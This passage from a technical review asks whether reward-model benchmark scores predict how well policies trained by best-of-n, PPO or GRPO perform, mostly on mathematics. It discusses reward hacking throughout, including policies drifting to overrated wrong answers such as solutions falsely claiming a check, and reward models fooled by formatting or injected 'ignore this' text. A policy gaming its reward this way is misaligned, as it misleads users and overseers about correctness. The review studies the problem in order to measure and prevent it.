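The PPO test uses the same 500 problems as the benchmarks and γ, which raises its correlations with both by an unknown amount.

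Gaokao-math is a cleaner check because its problems appear only in the final test. The strict three-against-three design has an r² above 0.9 there with both policies, so its scores carry over to new problems. The exam is harder for these policies, and the Mistral policy reached only 28.2% even with the best reward model. But the Gaokao test uses only best-of-n, the same method that produced γ, and the paper reports no PPO results on problems that the benchmarks had not already used.

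### Choosing a reward model from these scores

These uncertainties are too small to explain how poorly the RewardBench design predicts PPO accuracy. For the Mistral policy, its r² is 0.00, compared with 0.83 for the matrix design (Williams's test, p ≈ 0.003). The evidence from the Llama policy is weaker (0.25 compared with 0.82, p ≈ 0.05). The OpenAssistant model, which scored 95.1% on the RewardBench design, produced the least accurate policy in both sets of PPO runs.

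The order of the better designs remains unsettled for PPO, but this would have mattered little to a developer choosing a reward model for the Mistral policy. The six better designs in the table, which have an r² with γ of at least 0.678, all rank either Skywork-o1-Open-PRM or Qwen2.5-Math-PRM first, and these two PRMs differed by 0.8 points, or four problems, after PPO. The RewardBench design ranks ArmoRM first, and choosing it would have given an accuracy of 27.2% after PPO and 37.8% with best-of-64. Either PRM would have scored 2 to 3 points higher than ArmoRM after PPO and at least 15 points higher with best-of-64.

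## Do other studies find that benchmark scores predict the trained policy?

Kim and colleagues' PPO results cover at most ten reward models per policy. Other researchers have made similar comparisons, mostly with general chat prompts or with mathematics as one subject among several. They agree that benchmark accuracy predicts best-of-n results fairly well but disagree about how well it predicts the performance of the trained policy.

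These studies mostly report the correlation r, not r². An r of 0.7 corresponds to an r² of 0.49.

### Ten reward models with flipped labels

Because public reward models differ in many ways, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, made a cleaner comparison by training ten reward models from the same language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They flipped a different share of the training labels for each. They treated each reward model as the gold model and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 gold-proxy pairs. They measured a proxy's accuracy by how often it agreed with the gold model about the responses in RewardBench.

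For each combination, they optimised a policy against the proxy and another policy, with the same settings, against the gold model itself. Their outcome measure is

( J(π) − J(π₀) ) / ( J(π*) − J(π₀) )

where J is the average gold reward, π₀ the starting policy, π the policy optimised against the proxy and π* the one optimised against the gold model. If optimising against the gold model raises the gold reward by 2 points and optimising against the proxy raises it by 1.4, the ratio is 0.7.

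The correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak and found that proxies with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. If a developer always chose the most accurate proxy, the resulting policy's reciprocal rank would average 0.63 under best-of-n and 0.52 under PPO. Choosing at random among nine proxies would give 0.31, and always getting the second-best policy would give 0.5. Accuracy is therefore useful, but a developer who relied on it would often miss the best reward model.

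Some features of the experiment favoured accuracy as a predictor. All ten reward models shared a base model and differed mainly in label noise, which an accuracy test should detect easily. The researchers also used the same RewardBench prompts to measure accuracy and to optimise the policies. However, they ran PPO without a KL penalty, so the policies could move further from their starting point than they probably did in Kim and colleagues' runs.

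Accuracy did not predict overoptimisation well. When the gold model was trained on unflipped labels, the gold reward hardly fell as best-of-n sampling increased. When the gold model was trained with 15% of the labels flipped, the gold reward fell noticeably with nearly every proxy, even though some of these proxy-gold pairs had about the same accuracy as pairs with the unflipped gold model.

### Mathematics on its own

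Wen and colleagues also divided the prompts by subject. These are the rank correlations between a proxy's accuracy on each subject and the policy's outcome on the mathematics prompts:

| Accuracy measured on | Mathematics outcome, best-of-n | Mathematics outcome, PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Hard chat | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Code | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Mathematics | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| Safety | 0.28 | 0.31 |

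Accuracy on mathematics is clearly the best predictor of the mathematics outcome under best-of-n, but the worst of the five under PPO, where even accuracy on safety prompts predicts it better. Wen and colleagues suggest that training on one subject affects results on the others during PPO, because a single policy trains on all of them. For example, a policy that learns from the chat prompts to write shorter answers may also write shorter solutions to mathematics problems.

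RewardBench's flawed mathematics pairs may partly explain this. In Kim and colleagues' data, however, that design also fails under best-of-n, whereas here the correlation is 0.61. One possible reason for the difference is that the gold model and its proxies share a base model and most of their training data, so they probably also share stylistic preferences.

The mathematics outcome in this study is also a gold reward, not a count of correct answers. A policy could do well on it by writing wrong solutions that the gold model scores highly. The 0.15 is therefore a reason to distrust RewardBench's mathematics score as a guide to PPO, but it doesn't show that every mathematics benchmark would be a poor guide.

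### More responses per prompt

Increasing the number of responses per prompt from two to five raises the number of pairwise comparisons per prompt from one to ten. When Wen and colleagues made this change, the rank correlation between accuracy and the policy's outcome rose from 0.635 to 0.656 under best-of-n and from 0.642 to 0.671 under PPO. These gains are small, and the improvement in reliability was more useful. The reported spread around each correlation fell by more than half, from 0.039 to 0.015 under best-of-n and from 0.047 to 0.018 under PPO. With only two responses per prompt, the result depends much more on which two are in the benchmark.

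Most of the other methods tested for scoring the five responses, including correlations between the proxy's ranking and the gold model's, did about as well as plain accuracy. The exception was expected calibration error, which measures how closely a reward model's confidence matches how often it is right. Its correlation with the outcome was only 0.17 under best-of-n and 0.06 under PPO.

Five responses per prompt also mean more data, so the researchers repeated the test with the total number of responses fixed. Adding responses to each prompt was still generally better than adding prompts, though the advantage shrank as the benchmark grew. They then fixed the number of comparisons annotators would have to make, and simulated annotators who sometimes made mistakes. Under best-of-n, extra responses helped at first but soon stopped helping, and under PPO they had no significant advantage. The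 limit on annotation matters less in mathematics, where an answer key can label any number of solutions with almost no effort.

The source of the responses made no consistent difference. Under PPO, accuracy on responses from the policy's own starting model correlated slightly more strongly with the outcome (0.65) than accuracy on responses from three other models did (0.53 to 0.60). Under best-of-n, its correlation was the lowest of the four (0.64, against 0.68 to 0.70). This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that a benchmark can work without any solutions from the policy.

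The quality of the responses mattered more. Pairs with a middling chosen response and a poor rejected one best predicted best-of-n results, while pairs with a very good chosen response and a middling rejected one best predicted PPO results. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the amount of optimisation, since PPO pushes the policy towards high-reward responses, where the reward model then has to be accurate. If the same holds in mathematics, a benchmark meant for PPO should include wrong solutions that are nearly right, not only obvious failures.

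They also had GPT-4o rewrite a growing share of the benchmark's prompts, so that these no longer matched the prompts used for the policy. This had little effect under best-of-n, but under PPO the rank correlation kept falling as the share grew. Studies that use the same problems in the benchmark and the final test, as Kim and colleagues did with MATH500, may therefore find a higher correlation than they would with different problems.

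### Best-of-n with 113 reward models

Malik and colleagues avoided that overlap in RewardBench 2 by checking its prompts against twenty common tests of language models. For the mathematics subset, they drew five solutions per problem from each of eight models and took the most common answer as the correct one. A small language model then marked each solution against that answer. Because automatic marking often fails on rounding, units and long answers, they also checked every problem by hand. In one problem, a triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°, and all three rejected solutions wrongly call it obtuse.

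The RewardBench 2 paper tested 113 reward models, far more than any of the other studies. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open policy built on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, wrote 16 responses to each prompt in seven tests, including GSM8K and MATH, and each reward model picked the response it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and its average result on the seven tests was 0.87. With that many reward models, the standard 95% interval is only 0.82 to 0.91, but it should be wider because many of them were variants that the researchers had trained themselves. Scores on the mathematics subset predicted results on GSM8K, MATH and a programming test especially well.

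The result depends partly on the policy. Malik and colleagues also tried stronger policies, but these answered so many questions correctly that the choice of reward model made little difference. They kept the weaker policy because its 16 responses varied more in quality. A developer with a strong policy would need harder problems to see the same benefit from a better reward model.

The comparison with the original RewardBench also suggests that developers had been tuning their reward models to it. Scores on the two benchmarks agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for those Malik and colleagues had trained without aiming at either.

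### PPO and the reward model's lineage

The same study then used 17 of its reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT by PPO. The outcome is an average over nine general tests, and the policy scored 54.1 before training. The reward models fall into four groups:

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage as the policy, similar prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
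| Same lineage, trained on flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Same lineage, different prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The benchmark identified the worst reward models, but above a score of about 50 it did not predict the result of PPO for reward models of the policy's own lineage. The reward model that scored 49.8 produced a policy that averaged 60.2, while the one that scored 68.5 produced a policy that averaged 59.8. This confirms an earlier result by Ivison and colleagues (2024), who found, according to Malik and colleagues, that reward models with different benchmark accuracy performed similarly well in PPO.

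The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and the best results under best-of-n, but the policies trained with them barely improved. The comparison is quite well controlled, because two of them shared their training data, learning rate and number of epochs with a reward model built on Tulu 3 8B SFT. The Tulu-based reward model raised the policy to 60.4, and the two Llama-based ones only to 54.5 and 55.8. Repeating these runs with a weaker KL penalty did not close the gap.

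The Llama and Tulu models belong to the same family, as both are fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers limited the PPO runs to reward models that use the same tokenizer as the policy, and they did not test one from another family, such as Qwen. This omission matters for mathematics because the base model strongly affects the benchmark score. With the same training data, a reward model built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct got 71.6% of the mathematics problems right, while one built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct got 61.7%. A developer training a Llama-based policy can't assume that the Qwen-based reward model would work better.

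Across all 17 reward models, the published scores give a correlation of 0.72 between RewardBench 2 and PPO results. Without the three models trained on flipped labels, the correlation across the remaining 14 is −0.72. This negative correlation comes mostly from differences between lineages, so it doesn't show that accuracy is harmful. Among the nine reward models in the first row of the table, the correlation is about −0.3, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample this small. With best-of-n instead of PPO, the correlation across the same 14 models is +0.65.

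Other benchmarks would not have done better. For these 14 reward models, the correlation with PPO results is −0.72 for RM-Bench, −0.81 for the original RewardBench, and −0.72 for the correctness tasks from Frick and colleagues' *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024). Those tasks test whether a reward model can tell correct responses from incorrect ones on five existing tests, including MATH. Frick and colleagues had compared their benchmark scores with the results of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on a fixed set of response pairs. In PPO the policy keeps writing new responses during training, so a benchmark that predicts DPO results may not predict PPO results.

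Malik and colleagues conclude that developers should apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model, instead of using the published reward model directly. That seems the right lesson from the Llama comparison. But their results provide little evidence about overoptimisation, because for each reward model they report the best checkpoint from several PPO runs. They would still report 60 for a policy that reached 60 and then collapsed. They also don't report PPO results for mathematics separately.

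### Judges that give the right answer for the wrong reason

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two judges that write out their reasons before choosing between two responses. The judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had accuracies within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. With each judge providing the reward for training Qwen3-8B by PPO, the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on other tests, but the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

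The judges differed in their reasons. Suppose a judge prefers the kennel solution that ends in 147 to the one that ends in 56, but only because it has clearer headings. An ordinary benchmark counts this as correct, although the judge has missed the arithmetic error and might choose wrongly if the headings were swapped. Lai and colleagues therefore give credit only if the verdict is right and the reasons match a reference explanation:

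fidelity score = label accuracy × (1 − share of correct verdicts with unsound reasons)

On HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences over general responses, RRM-32B chose the right response 74.7% of the time but gave unsound reasons for 59.0% of those choices, so its fidelity score was 30.6%. Qwen3-14B chose the right response 74.1% of the time and had a fidelity score of 44.5%.

The researchers then compared both scores with the policy's average result on eight tests after PPO. For HelpSteer3, the correlation was 0.366 for label accuracy and 0.947 for the fidelity score. The gap was similarly large on the other two benchmarks.

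These figures appear to come from only seven judges. The paper lists results for policies trained with six judges, all Qwen3 models or fine-tuned versions of them, and RRM-32B would be the seventh. If the policy trained with RRM-32B averaged about 54.8, the results for all seven judges reproduce both published correlations. With so few judges, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.53 to 0.88 for label accuracy and from 0.68 to 0.99 for the fidelity score.

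RRM-32B also accounts for most of the gap between the two correlations. Without it, they are 0.81 for label accuracy and 0.90 for the fidelity score. The six remaining judges share the policy's lineage, which may have helped them, as it seems to have helped the Llama-based reward models in RewardBench 2.

Among the six, the fidelity score was not always the better predictor of the policy. Lai and colleagues trained one version of each Qwen3 judge only to get the verdict right. For the 14-billion-parameter judge, this raised label accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5% and lowered the fidelity score from 44.5% to 40.1%, but the resulting policy was slightly better (59.4 against 59.1). For the 8-billion-parameter judge, the fidelity score rose slightly and the policy got slightly worse. The evidence for the fidelity score comes mainly from RRM-32B, which scored badly on it, and from the two judges trained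 to give sound reasons. Those two judges produced the best policy at each size, which is good evidence that sound reasons help, though the correlation of 0.947 is too imprecise to rely on.

Another weakness is that Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and decided whether each judge's reasons matched them. Its decisions agreed well with those of human annotators, but the researchers checked only 53 cases.

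### Does this carry over to mathematics?

The only mathematical tests among the eight in *R-Align* are the 2024 and 2025 papers of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong secondary-school students. The starting policy averaged 72.6% on these two tests. After training, all six policies with published results scored lower, with averages from 66.0% to 71.9%. The training prompts came from general conversations, so the improvement in the overall average came from chat and instruction-following tests.

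On the two AIME exams alone, the fidelity score has no advantage. Its correlation with the six policies' results is 0.45, compared with 0.52 for label accuracy, and with so few policies neither can be distinguished from zero. The striking result in *R-Align* is therefore about general chat. It may still apply to judges of mathematics, where a reference explanation could name the first wrong step, but testing this would require mathematical prompts and outcomes.

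In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) trained their policies with a reward model for general preferences before any reinforcement learning on mathematics, and report that this first stage substantially improved reasoning. They attribute the improvement to better responses overall, including less verbose ones. In the later mathematics stage, a program checked the answers in place of a reward model. If a reward model can improve mathematical results by making a policy more concise, a benchmark that only tests whether the reward model recognises correct solutions will miss part of its effect.

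A more recent study of judges, *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), also tested policies only on general tasks. It trained four judges from Gemma3-12B, each in a different way, and used each to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy for 100 steps of GRPO. The judge with the best average over seven benchmarks (70.3%) produced the best policy on all three tests of chat and instruction following, and the judge with the worst average (66.6%) produced the worst. The correlation is 0.99, but it depends almost entirely on the best judge, since the other three scored within a point of each other on the benchmarks and produced policies that performed almost equally well.

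All four policies improved on both chat tests, although the judges came from a different model family than the policy. The lineage problem in RewardBench 2 may therefore be smaller for judges that write out their reasons than for classifiers. But training lasted only 100 steps, and three of the four policies already did slightly worse than the starting policy on IFEval, a test of whether a model follows precise instructions.

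### Where the studies agree

The table lists correlations between benchmark scores and policy outcomes. Kim and colleagues' values are square roots of the r² values for their matrix design, and Wen and colleagues' mathematics values are rank correlations.

| Study | Subject of the outcome | Reward models | Optimisation | r | Do higher scores go with better policies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Mixed | 10 | Best-of-n | 0.75 | Yes |
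| Wen and colleagues | Mathematics | 10 | Best-of-n | 0.61 | Yes |
| Malik and colleagues | Mixed | 113 | Best-of-16 | 0.87 | Yes |
| Kim and colleagues | Mathematics | 14 | Best-of-64 | 0.87–0.88 | Yes |
| Wen and colleagues | Mixed | 10 | PPO | 0.64 | Yes, less reliably than under best-of-n |
| Wen and colleagues | Mathematics | 10 | PPO | 0.15 | Hardly |
| Malik and colleagues | Mixed | 17 | PPO | 0.72, or −0.72 without flipped labels | Only in identifying very poor reward models |
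| Lai and colleagues | Mixed | 7 | PPO | 0.37 for labels, 0.95 with sound reasons | Mainly when the reasons count |
| Lai and colleagues | Mathematics | 6 | PPO | 0.52 for labels, 0.45 with sound reasons | Unclear |
| Li and colleagues | Chat and instructions | 4 | GRPO | 0.99 | Yes, but because of one judge |
| Kim and colleagues | Mathematics | 9–10 | PPO | 0.91 | Yes |

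## Why can equally accurate reward models train different policies?

Two reward models with the same pairwise accuracy can train policies as different as those Wen and colleagues found, because pairwise accuracy measures only how often a reward model ranks a pair correctly. The policy also depends on which solutions the reward model misranks, how far apart its scores are, and how it scores solutions that the policy starts to write only during training.

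### One rare mistake

Suppose that on every problem, 30% of a policy's solutions are correct, 69% are wrong in an ordinary way, and 1% are wrong in an unusual way. On the kennel problem, for example, an unusual wrong solution might give the answer 56 and include a false statement that the result was checked. Reward model A ranks correct solutions above ordinary wrong ones but gives the unusual wrong ones the highest scores. Reward model B never overrates a wrong solution, but it ranks one in 70 correct solutions below all the wrong ones.

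One in 70 wrong solutions is of the unusual kind, so A gets 69 out of 70 comparisons right. B also gets 69 out of 70 right, because it fails only on the correct solutions it underrates. Both have a pairwise accuracy of 98.6% on the policy's own solutions.

With A, best-of-n returns a correct solution if none of the n solutions is of the unusual kind and at least one is correct. The chance of drawing no unusual solution is 0.99ⁿ, which includes the cases where all n are ordinary wrong ones. Those have a probability of 0.69ⁿ, so the accuracy is

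0.99ⁿ − 0.69ⁿ

With reward model B, best-of-n fails only if the n samples include none of the correct solutions that B ranks properly, so for n above 1 the accuracy is almost exactly 1 − 0.704ⁿ.

| Solutions drawn (n) | Accuracy with A | Accuracy with B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 73% | 75% |
| 10 | 88% | 97% |
| 16 | 85% | 99.6% |
| 64 | 53% | Almost 100% |
| 1,024 | Almost 0% | Almost 100% |

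A's accuracy peaks at ten solutions and then falls, much like the true reward in Gao and colleagues' curves. The unusual mistake rarely appears in small samples, so it does little harm there. But it appears in 47% of samples of 64 solutions, and A selects it whenever it appears. B's mistakes hardly matter, because best-of-n only requires that a correct solution rank first.

Whether a benchmark separates A from B depends on its design. With one correct solution against nine wrong ones from this policy, A gets 88% of the problems right under the strict rule and B gets 98.6%. With three correct solutions against three wrong ones, both get 95.8%, because the strict rule penalises one underrated correct solution as much as one overrated wrong one. This is a weakness of the three-against-three design, although the two designs tracked γ about equally well in Kim and colleagues' data. Real reward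 models probably make both kinds of mistake. If the wrong solutions come from other language models that never make the unusual mistake, A scores 100% and ranks above B.

### The gap between scores

Now take two reward models that make no mistakes at all. One scores every correct solution 0.02 points above every wrong one, and the other scores it 1 point above. They get the same result on any test of accuracy and select equally well in best-of-n, but they can train very different policies. With a KL penalty of weight β, the policy that maximises the training objective is

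π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

Training to this optimum multiplies the odds of a correct solution by exp(gap/β). With β at 0.05, a gap of 0.02 multiplies the odds by about 1.5 and raises the policy's accuracy from 30% to 39%. A gap of 1 multiplies them by about 485 million and raises the policy's accuracy to almost 100%. A developer who knew the gap was small could compensate by dividing β by 50, but a benchmark that reports only the reward model's accuracy doesn't measure the gap.

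The gap also determines how much harm A's mistake does. Suppose A scores ordinary wrong solutions 0, correct ones 0.8 and the unusual wrong ones 0.9. With the same penalty, the optimal policy is 80% correct. If A scores correct solutions 0.6 instead, the optimal policy is only 7% correct, although A ranks the solutions in the same order.

The formula describes the end of training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied how quickly training gets there. Their key quantity is reward variance, which is half the average squared difference between the scores of two solutions that the policy writes independently to the same problem:

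Var[ r(x, y) ] = ½ · E[ ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) )² ]

For the policy that is right 30% of the time, the reward variance is 0.21 times the squared gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers. That is 0.000084 for a gap of 0.02 and 0.21 for a gap of 1. Razin and colleagues prove that the time the policy needs to improve by a given amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the average reward variance at the start of training. V differs by a factor of 2,500 in this example, so the lower bound on the time is about 14 times larger with the small gap. Low variance slows training because it makes both the gradient of the training objective and the higher derivatives small, so the gradient can't grow quickly.

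They also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy arbitrarily slowly, while an almost completely inaccurate one can train it quickly. The accurate model ranks every solution correctly but gives nearly the same score to all the solutions that the policy is likely to write. The inaccurate model ranks the other solutions almost entirely in the wrong order but scores one good solution much higher than all of them, so the policy quickly learns to write that solution.

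Both results assume exact gradients and infinitely small training steps. The comparison of accurate and inaccurate reward models also assumes that the policy has a separate adjustable parameter for every possible output, so learning about one solution does not affect solutions of a different kind. The comparison shows that such reward models exist but does not show that they are common.

### Testing reward variance

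Razin and colleagues tested the theory on chat prompts, with ArmoRM as the gold reward model. They trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of responses from the policy and responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. For a sixth, they took ArmoRM itself and divided its scores by 1,000 on half of the training prompts, which left every ranking unchanged. They rescaled each model's scores to the same overall spread and measured variance and accuracy for a 2.8-billion-parameter policy:

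| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM (gold reward) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

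They trained the policy with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response's score with the average score of the other responses to the same prompt. Training on the compressed version of ArmoRM raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the proxy reward models raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell.

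Across six reward models, the increase in gold reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The average of variance and accuracy correlated most strongly, at 0.94. The negative correlation with accuracy is weak evidence about ordinary reward models, because variance and accuracy rank the five trained proxies in the same order. Only the artificially compressed model ranks differently on the two measures.

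In another check, with a 1-billion-parameter policy, Razin and colleagues rescaled every reward model to the same average variance and found the same pattern. Since the average variance no longer differed, the better proxies may have done better partly because they were more accurate on the policy's own responses.

### When the scale doesn't matter

Best-of-n uses only the ranking of responses, so the size of the gap between their rewards doesn't affect it. Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n. This is one reason accuracy predicts best-of-n results better than it predicts the results of training.

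GRPO also removes much of the effect, because standardising each group's scores cancels any constant factor. If three of ten solutions are correct, the correct ones get an advantage of about +1.5 and the wrong ones about −0.65, whether their scores differ by 0.02 or 1. GRPO would also undo almost all of the compression in Razin and colleagues' sixth reward model, because the factor of 1,000 applied to all responses to the same prompt. They used GRPO in a separate comparison of public reward models, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compressed scores.

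The normalisation creates a different problem when there is nothing useful to learn from a group. Suppose three solutions are all correct and score 0.700, 0.701 and 0.702. GRPO gives them advantages of −1.2, 0 and +1.2, the same as if they had scored 0, 0.5 and 1. If the last one scored higher only because of its layout, the update pushes the policy towards that layout as strongly as it would normally push it towards a correct answer. The effect of a reward model under GRPO therefore depends on how the gap between correct and wrong solutions compares with the differences among equally correct ones.

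Such groups may become more common as training continues. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that reward models often give nearly identical scores to all the responses in a group, especially late in training, when the responses become more alike. Its experiments concern dialogue and summarisation, but the same thing should happen in mathematics as the policy comes to solve a problem, or make the same mistake on it, nearly every time.

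### When the policy changes

Training also changes which solutions the reward model scores. One version of A, for example, scores ordinary wrong solutions 0, correct ones 0.6 and the unusual wrong ones 0.9. At the optimum for this version, 93% of the policy's solutions contain the unusual mistake, and almost no ordinary wrong solutions remain. A's pairwise accuracy on the policy's solutions falls from 98.6% to almost 0%, although A hasn't changed.

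In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on responses from one set of language models, labelled by a gold model, then tested them on new prompts with responses from either the same language models or different ones. For a standard classifier with the Bradley-Terry loss, agreement with the gold model's ranking (Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.705 with responses from the same language models and 0.587 with responses from different ones. Without ties, this is a drop in pairwise accuracy from about 85% to 79%. Training a policy also gives the reward model unfamiliar responses, though it isn't the same as switching to other language models.

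Hong and colleagues attribute the poor generalisation to the Bradley-Terry loss. The loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses widens. This causes the hidden states (the vectors from which the reward model computes its scores) to vary greatly in magnitude, which makes scores on unfamiliar responses unreliable. Hong and colleagues added a penalty that discourages extreme scores by keeping the sum of the scores in each training batch close to zero. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against the standard reward model, the gold reward stagnated in the second half of training, but it kept rising when they used the reward model trained with the penalty.

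They then compared two 8-billion-parameter reward models with almost identical scores on RM-Bench:

| | Standard reward model | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, overall | 70.1% | 70.2% |
| RM-Bench, mathematics | 62.1% | 61.2% |
| RM-Bench, easy pairs | 88.4% | 85.0% |
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 47.8% | 52.1% |
| Average response length of the trained policy | 2,180 | 1,337 |
| Trained policy's win rate, adjusted for length | 8.41% | 9.02% |

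The win rates come from AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat test judged by GPT-4, on which the starting policy scored 2.59%. They are so close that the clearest difference is in length. Responses are 39% shorter under the reward model with the penalty, probably because it is more accurate on the hard pairs, where the wrong response has the more elaborate style. The standard model favours elaborate responses more strongly, which the overall average doesn't show. Hong and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues' earlier finding that accuracy on the hard pairs correlates best with the trained policy's performance, while accuracy on the easy pairs has almost no correlation with it.

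The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the standard model was another team's published version and its training may have differed in other ways. Also, the trained policies were tested on chat, and the penalty slightly lowered accuracy on RM-Bench's mathematics pairs.

### Similar under best-of-n, different under PPO

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared selection with training more directly in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. They trained reward models on chat preferences that annotators disagreed about. One model learned from the share of annotators who preferred each response, and another from the majority vote alone. A third, called the Gaussian model, predicted an average score for each response and a variance expressing uncertainty about that score.

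The three reward models performed similarly under best-of-n, with a larger reward model supplying the gold reward. Under PPO, the gold reward soon declined with the majority-vote and Gaussian models, which Fang and colleagues attribute to reward hacking. RewardBench scores would not have predicted this, because these two models scored higher (75.9% and 73.2%, respectively) than the model trained on vote shares (71.7%), which did not show the same rapid decline.

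The size of the score gaps may partly explain the difference. A model trained on majority votes treats a 3–2 vote like a unanimous one, and Fang and colleagues found that it put larger gaps between responses than the model trained on vote shares. Unless the researchers rescaled the scores before PPO, the same KL penalty would have held the policy back less. Larger gaps speed up training, as Razin and colleagues' theory predicts, but they also move the policy faster towards responses that the reward model overrates. The size of the gaps would not affect best-of-n.

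Fang and colleagues' own method adds rough quality labels, such as good, normal and bad, to help the Gaussian model separate a response's quality from the uncertainty about it. Reward models trained this way stayed stable under PPO. They also selected better responses under best-of-n when the researchers ranked them by a cautious estimate, the average score minus a multiple of the predicted standard deviation. This should help with rare mistakes like A's, provided the reward model predicts high uncertainty for them. However, the quality labels came from a strong reward model or a language-model judge, so part of the improvement may come from better training data.

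### What a benchmark would need to measure

Finding rare mistakes takes many wrong solutions. If one wrong solution in 70 has a particular flaw, a benchmark needs about 208 wrong solutions for a 95% chance of including that flaw. Nine per problem are enough if the flaw occurs on many problems, but if it is specific to one problem, nine have only a 12% chance of including it. It takes less work to draw many solutions from the policy and check only the ones that the reward model scores highest. In mathematics, these can be checked against the answer key, and 64 solutions per problem would be enough to expose A.

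A benchmark could capture score gaps by reporting the difference between the average scores of correct and wrong solutions to the same problem, divided by the spread of the correct solutions' scores. This ratio doesn't change if a developer multiplies all the scores by a constant, so it would allow a fair comparison between public reward models. For training without GRPO's normalisation, developers would also need to know how much the gap varies from problem to problem, because a single scaling factor can't correct a reward model that separates solutions well on some problems and hardly at all on others.

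Both measurements should use solutions from the policy that the reward model will train. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, the proxy with the highest accuracy on UltraFeedback responses had the lowest accuracy on the policy's own responses. They found that reward models with this combination trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

Razin and colleagues prove that no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy. Their proof uses two reward models that each give a high score to a different good solution. A policy that almost never writes one of these solutions learns very little from the reward model that scores it highly, but may learn quickly from the other. They also trained several policies against four public reward models with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9. Which reward model raised the gold reward most depended on the policy. The one with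 the lowest RewardBench score had the highest reward variance for every starting policy. Training against it produced the largest increase in the reward being optimised, but it was too inaccurate to raise the gold reward as much as the best of the others.

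## Do tests with altered or faulty solutions foresee reward hacking?

The benchmarks discussed so far mostly compare ordinary solutions, but a policy in training can drift towards solutions unlike any in a benchmark. Researchers have tried to anticipate this by altering solutions and comparing the reward model's scores before and after. The score should hardly change if the alteration leaves the mathematics intact, and should fall if it introduces a mistake. A reward model that fails either test has a weakness that a policy might exploit.

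### Rewording and reformatting

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applies 28 transformations to the pairs in RewardBench. None of the transformations should change which response is better, so a drop in pairwise accuracy means the reward model's scores depended on something other than content.

Ten of the 28 apply to mathematics, and nine of these are general templates. They put quotation marks around the text, add spaces around punctuation, add a random Twitter handle or web address at the end, add empty phrases such as "and true is true" at the end, encode the problem in one of two simple ciphers, or insert the chosen solution before or after the problem with an instruction to ignore it. Wu and colleagues do not apply paraphrasing or typing errors to mathematics, presumably because one changed digit can make a correct solution wrong.

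The tenth transformation targets another flaw in RewardBench's mathematics pairs. Every chosen solution puts its final answer in a box, and every rejected one puts it under an "Answer" heading. Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats and tested ten leading reward models. These are some of the results:

| Reward model | Accuracy before the swap | Accuracy after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Internlm2-20b-reward | 94% | 95% |
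| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 98% | 91% |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | 91% | 86% |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B (a judge) | 97% | 83% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 95% | 73% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 91% | 71% |

The ten models' scores drop by about 10 points on average. A model that relied only on the format would have fallen far below 50%, and none did. But the swap doesn't remove the differences in length and authorship, so even the lower scores probably overstate how well these models recognise correct mathematics.

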